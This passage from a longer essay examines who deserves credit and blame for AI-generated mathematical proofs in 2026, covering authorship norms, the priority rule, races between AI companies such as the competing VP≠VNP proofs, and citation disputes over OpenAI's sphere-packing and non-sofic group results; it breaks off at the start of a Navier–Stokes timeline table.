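Scientists who heard Duede and Friedman's argument suggested that a discoverer needs *standing* to present a finding to the scientific community, which could mean being trusted, taking part in the exchange of reasons, or holding the right credentials. Duede and Friedman concede that today's AI systems typically lack standing, but they regard this as a historical accident that may soon look arbitrary. They also point out that an outsider whom nobody listened to could still make a genuine discovery, and they illustrate this with a variation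 on the story of Ignaz Semmelweis. Semmelweis was a physician who found that hand-washing reduced deaths in a maternity ward, and his colleagues ostracized him.

Standing is partly a matter of prejudice, but it also has a practical use. Duede and Friedman themselves note that if discoverers have to explain why a finding matters, other scientists waste less time on weak claims. If an AI system can't give that explanation, someone else has to, which is a good reason to want a human presenter even for a discovery that no human made.

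Some scientists already separate discovery from responsibility in this way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls the robot scientist Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Adam, which King helped to develop, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to decide between them and ran those experiments with laboratory robots. Yet King lists moral responsibility among the things human scientists are still better at.

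### Responsibility without credit

OpenAI's statement of August 2026 makes the same division. Its staff take responsibility for the ten proofs being correct but attribute the arguments to the company's system. The argument for this is that it is honest about who found the proofs. People who sign a proof as its authors imply that they were able to find it, and colleagues will rely on that when deciding whom to hire. OpenAI says a false claim of human authorship would also misrepresent "the nature of genuine human intellectual work."

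OpenAI expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people concerned about AI's effect on mathematics, including those who had signed the Leiden Declaration. At least one of the Declaration's authors was unimpressed. Harris's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes a private message in which this person called it "very clever and extremely political" for OpenAI's team to take "all responsibility and no credit".

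This point has some merit. The staff disclaim credit for the arguments, but the company still gets plenty, because it owns the system and was about to start selling it. The announcement introduces Astra as OpenAI's "next major model". If people react as they did in the experiment by Epstein and colleagues, attributing the proofs to Astra will also shift credit toward the company that built it. But none of this makes the attribution false, and neither Harris nor his correspondent argues that people at OpenAI found the proofs.

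A more practical objection is that OpenAI took on less responsibility than the Declaration asks for. It vouched for correctness, but the Declaration also holds authors responsible for citations, and critics soon accused OpenAI of leaving relevant earlier work out of the August papers.

### Everyone whose work went in

Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2023) argue in *Diffusing the Creator* that a collective creates an AI system's output, and that it is misleading to ask who *the* creator is. The collective can include users, developers, the people who made the training data and sometimes the AI system itself. The strength of each member's claim to credit depends on what they contributed. The idea grew out of their earlier account of scientific discovery. On that account, AI systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can belong to the group that makes a discovery.

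They assess each contribution on several features, starting with relevance and control. They judge relevance by asking how the output would have differed without the contribution. Suppose Jo paints a picture while Jake hands her the brushes she asks for. Jake's help makes no difference to the painting. If Jerome suggests brushes and discusses the work with her as she paints, the painting would be different without him, so he has a stronger claim to credit than Jake.

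Control is the ability to steer an output precisely and reliably. If Jake types "cat on a mat" into an image generator and is happy with whatever appears, he has little control, because a different random starting point would have given him a different picture. Jo has much more control if she keeps refining her prompts until she gets the image she had in mind. Khosrowi and colleagues treat control as zero-sum, so any control the user lacks belongs to the system.

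By this standard, the person who ran the unit distance prompt had little control over the resulting argument, and the model had a great deal. The number theorists whose theorems the proof uses score highly on relevance, since the proof would fail without those theorems. The framework therefore explains why several answers to "whose proof is it?" seem partly right. It doesn't provide a way to turn these claims to credit into a list of names or a division of prize money, and Khosrowi and colleagues don't suggest otherwise.

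The relevance test works less well for training data. In August 2026, MIT researchers reported that the more data an image generator learns from, the less any single example affects a given picture (*When AI art has no author*, 2026). They call this *attribution decay*. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) includes an illustration from a model trained on public-domain works by 744 artists, showing how one image would have looked if the researchers had left out each artist in turn. This is almost exactly the test that Khosrowi and colleagues propose. Because it removes contributors one at a time, it misses what they contribute together. If removing any one artist barely changes the picture, then no individual artist has much of a claim, even though the model could have learned nothing without artists.

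Credit may be easier to assign for mathematics than for pictures. Readers can see which earlier theorems a proof uses and credit the people who proved them without knowing what was in the training data. It is harder to tell where a model got a method or strategy, because a proof can use one without stating it as a theorem.

### Public knowledge before personal credit

Others doubt that tracing all these contributions should be a priority. The mathematician David Bachman explains that credit matters to his colleagues because they can spend years on one theorem and get a single line on a CV, and everything else, such as grants, promotion and invitations, depends on other people knowing who proved it. But in *The Leiden Declaration*, he considers some loss of credit unavoidable.

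Bachman's argument is that mathematicians cite the theorems they use directly, but usually not the older results those theorems depend on. If AI systems go on to produce most new proofs, later proofs will mostly cite other AI-generated ones, and human work will be further and further back in the chain of citations. He regards proven mathematics as a product of humanity as a whole, and suggests that losing individual credit "may just be the price to pay for this kind of progress."

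He says AI developers "absolutely need to address" careless citation, and he wants mathematicians to develop new ways to recognize human contributions. But he accepts the gradual dilution that would happen even if everyone followed the current rules. The Declaration's working group gives more weight to existing norms and suggests that preserving its values may be worth delaying results.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that the purpose of research is to advance public knowledge and understanding, not to give researchers a rewarding experience. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but refuse because they value the slow human process of running experiments. He thinks that if mathematical problems matter to the public, anyone who wants to reserve some for humans should explain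 what the public gains by waiting.

This is a strong argument against banning AI from certain problems, but not for leaving anyone's name off the solutions. Juhász himself separates competition from proper attribution, and calls it unacceptable to run off with an idea a colleague has shared. Naming a source usually takes far less time than finding a proof, so in most cases the public can have both the result and the names. The trade-off Bachman describes arises only where the search for sources would be long or hopeless.

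Gowers also expects individual ownership of theorems to fade, and compares theorems without owners to stars, most of which have no names. He would still give people credit, but for different work. If one person gets a language model to solve an important problem at the first attempt, and another works through the solution and explains it so that other mathematicians can learn from it, Gowers thinks the second person should get "the lion's share of the credit". He worries that people will stop putting in the years it takes to become an expert, and that the mathematical literature will grow enormously while nobody is left who understands it.

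Gowers's proposal treats credit as a way to encourage work that mathematics needs, whereas scientists have traditionally given most of it to the source of a result. The two can conflict, because someone can explain a proof beautifully without having discovered it, and readers would need to know which of the two a person was being praised for. He also admits that AI systems may eventually write better explanations than people do, in which case the same argument would support rewarding something else.

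### Does credit have to come with blame?

The underlying disagreement is about whether whoever takes the credit must also take the blame. The Declaration and ACM's policy assign both to the same people, while OpenAI and King separate them.

In *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that credit and blame have different requirements. People can deserve blame for a bad outcome they never intended if they caused it through recklessness or negligence, but deserving credit for a good outcome requires something more demanding, such as effort or talent. Generative AI makes this difference matter more because it lets people produce good work with little of either.

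Someone who types one prompt, receives a proof and posts it unread deserves blame for not checking if the proof is wrong and other people waste weeks on it, but hardly any praise if it is right. It is therefore coherent to take responsibility for a result without claiming credit for it, and this is a reasonable position for the OpenAI employees who prepared the August manuscripts. It is a less reasonable position for the company, because building the model took a great deal of effort and talent. The people who built it deserve credit for something, though it may be for the model rather than for each theorem.

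The asymmetry does not support naming an AI system as an author. It explains how a person can deserve blame without deserving credit, whereas an AI author would receive credit but could not be blamed. There is a limited precedent for crediting an author who cannot be held responsible. ACM lets a paper list someone who met its authorship criteria but died before publication, if their estate permits it. That person cannot correct errors, and the surviving authors answer for the paper.

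A reader of Harris's blog proposed something similar for AI. The reader argued that because ACM already makes every human author responsible for all of a paper, it could let them list an AI system as a co-author without anyone escaping responsibility. SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools* quotes ACM's revised policy, which seems to fit this idea because it holds the named authors accountable for problematic content whatever its source. The proposal works formally, but people may see the human authors as less responsible once an AI system's name appears beside theirs, much as Epstein and colleagues' participants did with the human artist.

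Another reader argued that whoever gets the credit for a publication's good points should take the blame for its bad ones, so an AI company that wants credit for its software's successes should accept liability for the harm the software does. This is best read as a claim about incentives. People who stand to lose something if a result is wrong have a reason to check it before they announce it. The argument counts against arrangements in which one party gets the praise and another, with less power to prevent mistakes, faces the complaints, but it doesn't require credit and blame to be equal or to go together in every case.

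Ordinary people also seem to judge credit and blame somewhat differently. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced a beneficial or harmful text with a standard language model, with a model personalized to that person, or without AI. They generally gave the user more credit for a beneficial text when the model was personalized than when it was standard. For harmful texts, the type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. British participants blamed people more for a harmful text produced with either model than for one produced without AI.

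This is roughly what we would expect from the asymmetry. A model fine-tuned on someone's earlier writing carries over some of that person's skill and effort, which matter for credit, but fine-tuning does not change how well the person can check the output. However, a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist. Earp and colleagues also asked only about human users, so their results do not show how people would divide credit between a user, an AI system and the company behind it, and a survey cannot establish who deserves what.

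Perhaps nobody fully earns the credit for some results. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who helped write the 2023 paper on the asymmetry, had earlier called such cases *achievement gaps*. These arise when automation produces something valuable but people contribute too little for it to count as their achievement. They are the counterpart of the better-known responsibility gaps, in which a machine does harm and no person seems to be at fault.

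Gowers says he twice watched GPT-5.6 Pro solve, at the first attempt, a problem that he liked and had thought hard about with much younger collaborators, who wrote the prompts with his approval. He was glad to have the answers but also unsettled, and he compared the experience to losing the rug he was standing on. The mathematicians had worked hard on the problems, but their work didn't produce the solutions. A rule that every paper must have a human author would put someone's name on a proof like that without making it that person's achievement. Readers would still know whom to ask about a mistake, which seems reason enough to keep the rule, provided the paper also discloses what found the argument.

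## How rewarding the first to announce shapes research

The value of authorship depends largely on timing, because scientists give nearly all the credit for a result to whoever announces it first. This convention, called the priority rule, can make researchers work harder and publish sooner, but it can also make them careless or secretive. AI companies now compete under it too.

### Why scientists fight over priority

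In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why scientists quarrel so often about who was first. In one such quarrel, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both claimed to have invented calculus. The Royal Society appointed a committee to investigate, and Newton, the society's president, filled it with his supporters and steered its work.

Merton thought vanity alone couldn't explain why scientists fight over who was first. Many of the scientists in these disputes were otherwise modest, and friends with nothing to gain often pressed the claim for them. Merton took the friends' indignation as a sign that someone had broken a shared rule. Scientists prize originality and reward it with recognition, so withholding recognition seems unjust even to bystanders.

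Recognition is also the only property right a scientist has in a discovery. Merton wrote that property rights in science are "whittled down to just this one", in a passage that *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses as its epigraph. A patent holder can stop other people from using an invention, but a mathematician who publishes a theorem has no say in who uses it. Scientists have to share a result to get recognition for it, because colleagues can't recognize work they have never seen. Henry Cavendish found the laws of electrical force and resistance in the eighteenth century but left them in his notes. By the time James Clerk Maxwell published the notes in 1879, physicists had long since named the laws after Coulomb and Ohm.

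In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Merton argued that it is normal for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases, most of them involving two discoverers. He argued that many other discoveries appear to have a single author only because the other people working on them heard the news and gave up. This claim is hard to refute, since one can always suppose that somebody else would have made the discovery. But if it is even roughly right, the winner of a race often receives almost all the credit for giving the world a result only a little sooner than it would otherwise have had it.

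### Spreading effort across methods

Two philosophers have defended rewarding the first to announce, although it looks wasteful. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher pointed out that scientists who follow the evidence will all choose the most promising method, even when the community would do better if some tried another. His illustration loosely follows the search for the structure of DNA, in which some researchers took X-ray pictures and others built models. Scientists who want credit have a reason to spread out, because each may have a better chance of being first with a less promising method that few others are using.

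For example, suppose that four labs are choosing between methods A and B, at most one of which can succeed. Method A has a 60% chance of being workable and method B has a 30% chance, and each lab using a workable method independently has an even chance of finding the result. If *n* labs use a method, it then succeeds with probability $0.6(1-0.5^n)$ for A and $0.3(1-0.5^n)$ for B. Labs using the same method are equally likely to get the credit.

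| Labs on A | Labs on B | Chance of success | Each A lab's chance of credit | Each B lab's chance of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.5625 | 0.141 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 0.675 | 0.175 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.113 |

If all four labs pick method A, the likelier one, the chance of success is 0.5625. One lab can raise its own chance of credit from 0.141 to 0.150 by moving to method B, which also raises the overall chance of success to 0.675. No lab then gains by moving again, because a second lab that left A would lower its chance of credit from 0.175 to 0.113, and the lab on B would lose slightly by going back. Credit-seeking labs therefore settle with three on A and one on B, and no other split gives a higher chance of success.

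Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), added an explanation of why only the first discoverer should be rewarded. A second discovery of the same thing adds little to what society knows. If every team that eventually reached the goal got equal credit, too many scientists would work on weaker methods, since they could still get credit after a stronger method had succeeded. The priority rule leads more of them to choose the stronger method. Rewarding only the first discoverer makes no difference in the example, because A and B can't both succeed.

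This good result is rather fragile, though. A lab that joins others on a method takes some of its expected credit from them, so its reward can be much larger than its contribution. The fourth lab on A gets a 0.141 chance of credit but raises the chance of success by less than 0.04. If we lower B's 0.3 to 0.28, a lab working alone on B would have a 0.140 chance of credit, so all four labs would stay on A. The chance of success would then be 0.5625, compared with 0.665 if three labs worked on A and one on B. The argument also requires labs to know roughly how many others are using each method, and in secretive fields they often don't.

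### When one company can try everything

Kitcher and Strevens wrote about people and labs, which have to choose among methods. An AI company can put thousands of agents on every method at once. Neither philosopher discussed this case, so what follows extrapolates from the example.

A company that controls all four labs gets the credit whichever one succeeds, so it would choose the best split of agents between methods without any rivalry among the labs. With ten agents on each method, it would have a 0.899 chance of success, just below the maximum of 0.9. So the priority rule is no longer needed to spread effort across known methods, which was the main benefit Kitcher and Strevens claimed for it.

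Competition between companies, however, looks worse, because a second company that also puts ten agents on each method raises the overall chance of success by less than 0.001. Yet the second company can expect about half the credit, so it has a strong reason to repeat the work. In the example, only the cost of computation would discourage it, and for a famous problem the publicity may be worth far more. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), for example, OpenAI began the effort that put roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had fallen. Days after the company announced its result, 25 Fields medallists warned that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics.

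Having several independent groups is still useful for two reasons. First, the formulas assume that agents fail independently, but copies of one model probably get stuck in the same places, so a thousand of them may be no more likely to succeed than a few independent labs. Second, there is a 10% chance that neither A nor B works. More agents on those methods can't help with that, but a person or a different model might think of a third. Credit can still encourage people to look for one, provided they expect to have time to develop it before a company hears about it.

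The priority rule still rewards disclosure, because a company that has privately solved a problem gets no scientific credit until it publishes. This incentive may now be the better argument for the rule.

### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

Races to announce a result first have become close, as two recent proofs show. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic posted a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979, and OpenAI posted its own proof a few hours later. Both companies supplied versions that Lean had checked. Konstantin Kakaes reported on the proofs on 3 December in *Transformation*, *Quanta Magazine*'s weekly column on mathematics and AI.

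The conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is defined much like the determinant. For a two-by-two matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices, both combine the same products, but the determinant subtracts some of them while the permanent adds them all. The minus signs allow shortcuts that let a computer find the determinant of a large matrix quickly, but nobody knew whether similar shortcuts existed for the permanent.

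Valiant conjectured that computing the permanent of a matrix with *n* rows, using only addition and multiplication and reusing intermediate results, takes a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in *n*. VP is roughly the class of formulas that can be computed efficiently this way, and VNP is a class that contains both VP and the permanent, so the conjecture implies that the two classes differ. Researchers had long regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

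The two companies proved different bounds. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic showed the permanent requires at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ steps for some positive constant *c*, while OpenAI proved a bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any polynomial $n^k$ can be written as $2^{k\log n}$, so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, and either one settles Valiant's question. Anthropic has priority for the conjecture, and its bound is also the stronger of the two.

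Early commentators divided the credit differently. Kakaes presented the two as dual proofs, and Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, gave both bounds. Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), published on Computational Complexity the day after the release, calls the result the most important in the field that year and describes only Anthropic's proof. The priority rule may explain the omission, or he may not yet have seen the other paper. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first paper names only Claude as its author, so readers can't tell from it which person to credit.

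It is less clear that this was a multiple discovery in Merton's sense, which requires independence. Aaronson's first impression was that the techniques look similar. Both proofs compress a calculation and then finish with diagonalization, an old method of constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. Zhang (2026) also noted shared ideas, but differences at some key steps, in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. A few hours is very little time to invent a variant of a long proof, write it up and formalize it. So OpenAI most likely had its own proof already and released it when Anthropic went first, although neither company's public timing proves this.

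A month earlier, on 26 October, both companies had also announced disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain logic problems must be, as Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) notes. Merton would have expected some of these coincidences, since both companies' models learn from much the same literature and both companies want to solve the same famous problems. But he was counting simultaneous discoveries, not simultaneous announcements, and a company that holds a finished result has a strong reason to publish it the same day a rival publishes.

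Independence is even harder to judge when two groups use the same model. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* reports that, in July 2026, a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers in the University of California system proved the same result with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. They used the model in different ways. If the proofs depended mostly on the researchers' own choices, this was an ordinary double discovery. But if the model would have found the argument for almost anyone who asked, it was closer to two people consulting the same expert, and whoever asked first deserves much less credit than they would for being the first to find the proof themselves.

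### What racing costs

The losses from hurrying are easier to measure in structural biology than in mathematics, and the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have used the field's records in two studies. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing crystals and recording how they scatter X-rays. They upload the results to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps each one private until about the time its paper appears, typically two to six months later.

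Hill and Stein's *Scooped!* identifies 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams each uploaded the same structure before any of them could see a competitor's. These races involved about 5% of all projects. Because all the teams had finished the work, differences in how their papers fared mostly reflect the value that editors and readers place on being first. The winner was hard to predict from the teams' experience and reputation, which reduces the concern that better labs won more often and so exaggerated the effect.

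Being scooped did less damage than the priority rule implies. The second team's paper was almost 20% less likely to appear in a top ten journal and received 21% fewer citations, but it still got 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Most of the citation gap came from the journals, since papers in the same journal differed by only about 4%. However, scooped scientists also received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and the newcomers among them received 34% fewer.

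Reputation mattered as well as timing. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one got 65% of the citations, while an obscure lab that beat a well-known one got only 46%. A lone mathematician who publishes hours before a famous company may likewise get less credit than the company.

Scientists also overestimate how likely they are to be scooped and how much it would hurt them. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when the records suggest about 3%. They expected being scooped to reduce their citations by 59%, when the actual reduction was 21%. These beliefs may lead scientists to rush as though the winner took nearly everything, even where the rewards are fairly even. Pure mathematics may be closer to winner-take-all. Hill and Stein note that a second experiment has some value as a replication,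 which may be less true of a second proof.

The other study, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), examines how competition affects the work itself. A researcher who spends longer on a protein structure gets a better one but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. The most important structures attract the most competitors, so if researchers respond to this risk, they should rush those structures the most. Hill and Stein predicted each structure's importance from facts available before the project began, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th.

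Projects on important proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Researchers finished them roughly two and a half months sooner, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality here means technical measures such as resolution, the finest detail that the data can distinguish, not how interesting the protein was.

Important proteins might be harder to work on. To test this, Hill and Stein compared other researchers with structural-genomics groups, which have much less reason to race because their public funders want them to cover a wide range of structures and they publish only about a fifth of their results in journals. These groups' work was about as good as other researchers' on unimportant proteins but clearly better on important ones, which they also took more time over. By this estimate, competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. That is smaller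 than the raw gap but more trustworthy, because any difficulty that comes with important proteins should affect both kinds of researcher. In a survey experiment that included scientists in other fields, respondents who read that their project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

Other researchers later repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats, at $120,000 each, have cost between $2.3 and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, or between $1.5 and $8.8 billion if the cost per structure varies. That cost has to be weighed against the value of having the first structures some months earlier, which could be large for a protein that matters in an epidemic.

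Some journals now try to reduce the pressure to publish first with a grace period, during which they will still consider a paper after another team has published the same finding. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) simulated such protection in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*. When only the first to publish was rewarded, the simulated scientists came to run smaller and less reliable studies. Larger rewards for second place lessened the problem, and so did making each study harder to start. AI systems tend to make studies easier to start, so if the simulation is a good guide, they will make protection for runners-up more useful.

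Rushing probably harms AI-generated mathematics differently from how it harms protein structures. A rushed structure is less precise, but a theorem that Lean accepts is equally valid whether it took a day or a year. Rushing instead leaves people less time to explain the proof, search for earlier work, and check what the theorem means. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, partly illustrates this. When Levent Alpöge released his AI-assisted proof in November 2026, he published only the Lean code. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge said that he could not produce anything readable, and did not blame competition. But another mathematician, who had spent more than a decade on his own proposed solution, said that the announcement forced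 him to release it early.

### Claiming priority without telling

Researchers have long looked for ways to secure priority before they are ready to share a result. In 1610 Galileo sent Johannes Kepler 37 jumbled letters that could be rearranged into a Latin sentence saying he had seen the highest planet as three bodies, which was how Saturn and its rings looked through his telescope. If someone else had announced this first, Galileo could have unscrambled the letters to show that he already knew. Kepler tried to unscramble them himself and got a slightly faulty Latin verse about two moons of Mars. Anagrams have this weakness because the same letters can fit more than one discovery.

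A sealed note is more reliable. In November 1772, Antoine Lavoisier deposited one with the French Academy of Sciences, recording that sulfur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn. He had it opened the following May, after further experiments. The Academy could vouch for the date, and he could not revise the text to fit what he learned later. Both devices let researchers keep a claim secret while preserving a record of what it was and when they made it, so that others could later settle who had been first.

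On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each company's researchers had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography behind internet security while testing unreleased models (Anthropic 2026). The newer US standards for withstanding quantum computers do not have these weaknesses. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact timelines of discovery.

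They have a much better reason for secrecy than Galileo, who was protecting his lead. They are trying to keep attackers from exploiting the flaws before organizations can replace the affected systems. Anthropic did publish in July, when the danger was lower. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a weakened version of a standard cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

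The December statement, though, is a weaker claim to priority than an anagram. Nobody outside the companies can tell which was first, or whether the two found the same weakness. If one of them publishes an attack in 2028, the statement will not show that it had that attack in 2026. The companies did report to the US government, whose files may serve as a kind of sealed note, but the public can't ask to have it opened. The order of the names doesn't indicate priority either, since Anthropic's copy refers to "researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI" and OpenAI's copy reverses them.

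The companies still gain something from the announcement. Customers and investors learn that the companies' unreleased models can do this, without the details that other scientists would need to check the claim. Merton's rule that credit requires publication seems to hold for scientific credit but much less for commercial reputation. Hints can also do harm. Kakaes describes how rumors spread over Thanksgiving weekend that Anthropic could break the encryption used across the internet, until the company announced a far more limited result on the Monday. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained to him that the company had "irresponsibly let a rumor mill run amok".

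If an outside mathematician now finds one of these weaknesses and publishes it, that person will probably get the scientific credit. This has happened in cryptography before. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a method of public-key encryption in 1973, and his employers kept it secret. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently found essentially the same method and published it in 1977. GCHQ revealed Cocks's work twenty years later, and historians now mention him, but the method is still called RSA, after the three who published it.

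The companies could protect their claims without helping attackers. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or produce a different file with the same string. If each company had printed the hash of its findings in the December statement, readers could check that a paper released years later was the one the company held that day. This would work only if the hash function is not one of the algorithms the companies have learned to break.

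## Whose ideas are in an AI-generated proof: two disputes of 2026

A hash can prove that a company held a file on a certain day, but not where the ideas in the file came from. Mathematicians argued over that question twice in 2026. In August, some recognized published ideas in proofs OpenAI's model had generated. In September, a mathematician asked whether OpenAI had also benefited from work he had not yet published.

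### The sphere-packing proof

One of OpenAI's ten August results concerns how much of a space equal-sized balls can fill without overlapping. In three dimensions, the best arrangement is the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1,000 dimensions, nobody knows the best arrangement, so mathematicians prove upper limits on how much any arrangement can fill. For very high dimensions, the best limit had since 1978 been based on a bound by Grigory Kabatiansky and Vladimir Levenshtein, and OpenAI's model found a tighter one.

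The proof builds on a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. They turned the problem into a search for a function of distance that is never positive beyond some radius *r*, while its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a sum of waves, is never negative. Once the function is suitably scaled, a smaller *r* gives a tighter upper limit on the density. A good function is hard to find because squeezing a function tends to spread out its Fourier transform. The Mellin transform, which rewrites a function as a combination of powers of the distance, helps mathematicians handle both conditions together.

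OpenAI presented the use of the Mellin transform here as new. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, had already used it on these functions in a 2016 paper with a collaborator. OpenAI did not cite that paper. Miller (2026) reported in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" had returned the 2016 paper as its first hit. An hour later, the first hit was OpenAI's new posting.

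Miller admired the result but suggested that either OpenAI had been careless about citations or its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer find the right sources. The model may also have worked out the step independently, since the Mellin transform is a standard tool. But authors are supposed to search for earlier work even when they had an idea independently, and in this case the search would have taken a minute. OpenAI could have done that search without knowing how its model came up with the step.

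Miller went further in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, accusing the company of disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way". The US rules for federally funded research, which do not bind OpenAI here, treat plagiarism as misconduct only if it is intentional, knowing or reckless. Miller's evidence doesn't show intent, but recklessness is easier to argue because mathematicians had made the same complaint in May. That month, Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that a person who knew the related results and left them out of the unit distance paper would have committed "professional malpractice".

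OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and promised small updates to the paper. Miller, who had found no contact address on the work, wrote on 16 August that he had still not heard from the company.

### The non-sofic group

Another of the ten results concerns groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is *sofic* if permutations of a finite set, like shuffles of a deck of cards, can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy. The notion goes back to work by Mikhail Gromov in 1999. For more than 25 years nobody found a group that wasn't sofic, and then OpenAI's Astra model proved that one exists.

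The Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics in Budapest (2026) explained how the proof uses two earlier theorems. Gábor Kun, who works at the institute, proved the first in 2016. It concerns finite networks that imitate groups with a rigidity condition called Kazhdan's property (T). After negligible changes, such a network splits into *expanders*, networks in which every part has many links to the rest. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom, of the Dresden University of Technology, showed that if a good imitation of one group consists of a single expander, then a second group whose operations commute with the first group's must be easy to approximate by finite groups.

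Kun's theorem gives many expanders, but the Kun–Thom theorem needs just one, so Astra's argument matches the separate expanders and extracts a single one from them. It then applies the Kun–Thom theorem to a copy of Thompson's group V, which cannot be approximated in the required way. This contradiction shows that the larger group containing that copy cannot be sofic.

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the result stunned him until he read it as he would a human's paper. He and some colleagues then traced the key step to ideas in the 2016 and 2019 papers and concluded that it was less novel than it had seemed. Thom called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Tracing the sources narrowed the claim for Astra from an unexpected solution to a new way of joining two known theorems. Specialists still built on the result. By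 20 August, according to MathWorld, Fournier-Facio had posted a paper on a non-sofic group with an additional property, and Kun and Thom had posted one on another family of examples.

The main problem in this case was OpenAI's announcement, which described all ten problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Most readers would take this to mean that people were stuck, when Kun and Thom had proved a crucial theorem only seven years earlier. One could defend the sentence by stressing "main result", because nobody had found a non-sofic group. OpenAI later changed the wording. The paper itself names Kun's theorem and the Kun–Thom theorem as its principal inputs. Fournier-Facio thought that the company's mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas properly and blamed its "big PR machine".

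A proof can cite everything it should and still obscure what is new. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complained that the write-up of another of the ten results explains routine preparation at length, then introduces what Yuen considered the crux deep in the paper without pointing it out. Human authors who want credit have a good reason to put the new idea up front, but that incentive didn't apply to the model, so readers had to find the idea themselves.

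### Navier–Stokes: who did what, and when

The August critics were looking for published papers, which anyone can read. The September dispute was harder to investigate because the work in question was private.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them would earn the prize. Statements A and B say that a flow always stays smooth if no outside force acts on it. C and D say that a flow can blow up under some smooth outside force. In each pair, one statement covers fluid that fills all of space, and the other covers a flow that repeats at regular intervals in space.

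Most researchers used computer simulations to look for blowups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes an alternative that Luis Martínez-Zoroa began in his 2021 dissertation and developed with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. They stack infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, so that the combined flow blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of these forces can be rough. By 2023 they had produced such a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Winning the prize this way would require including viscosity and making the total force smooth.

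Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, took up this approach as a personal project. They used several AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Unless the table names another source, the dates below come from Buckmaster's public statement and from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

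| Date in 2026 | Event | Who gives the date |
|---|---|---|
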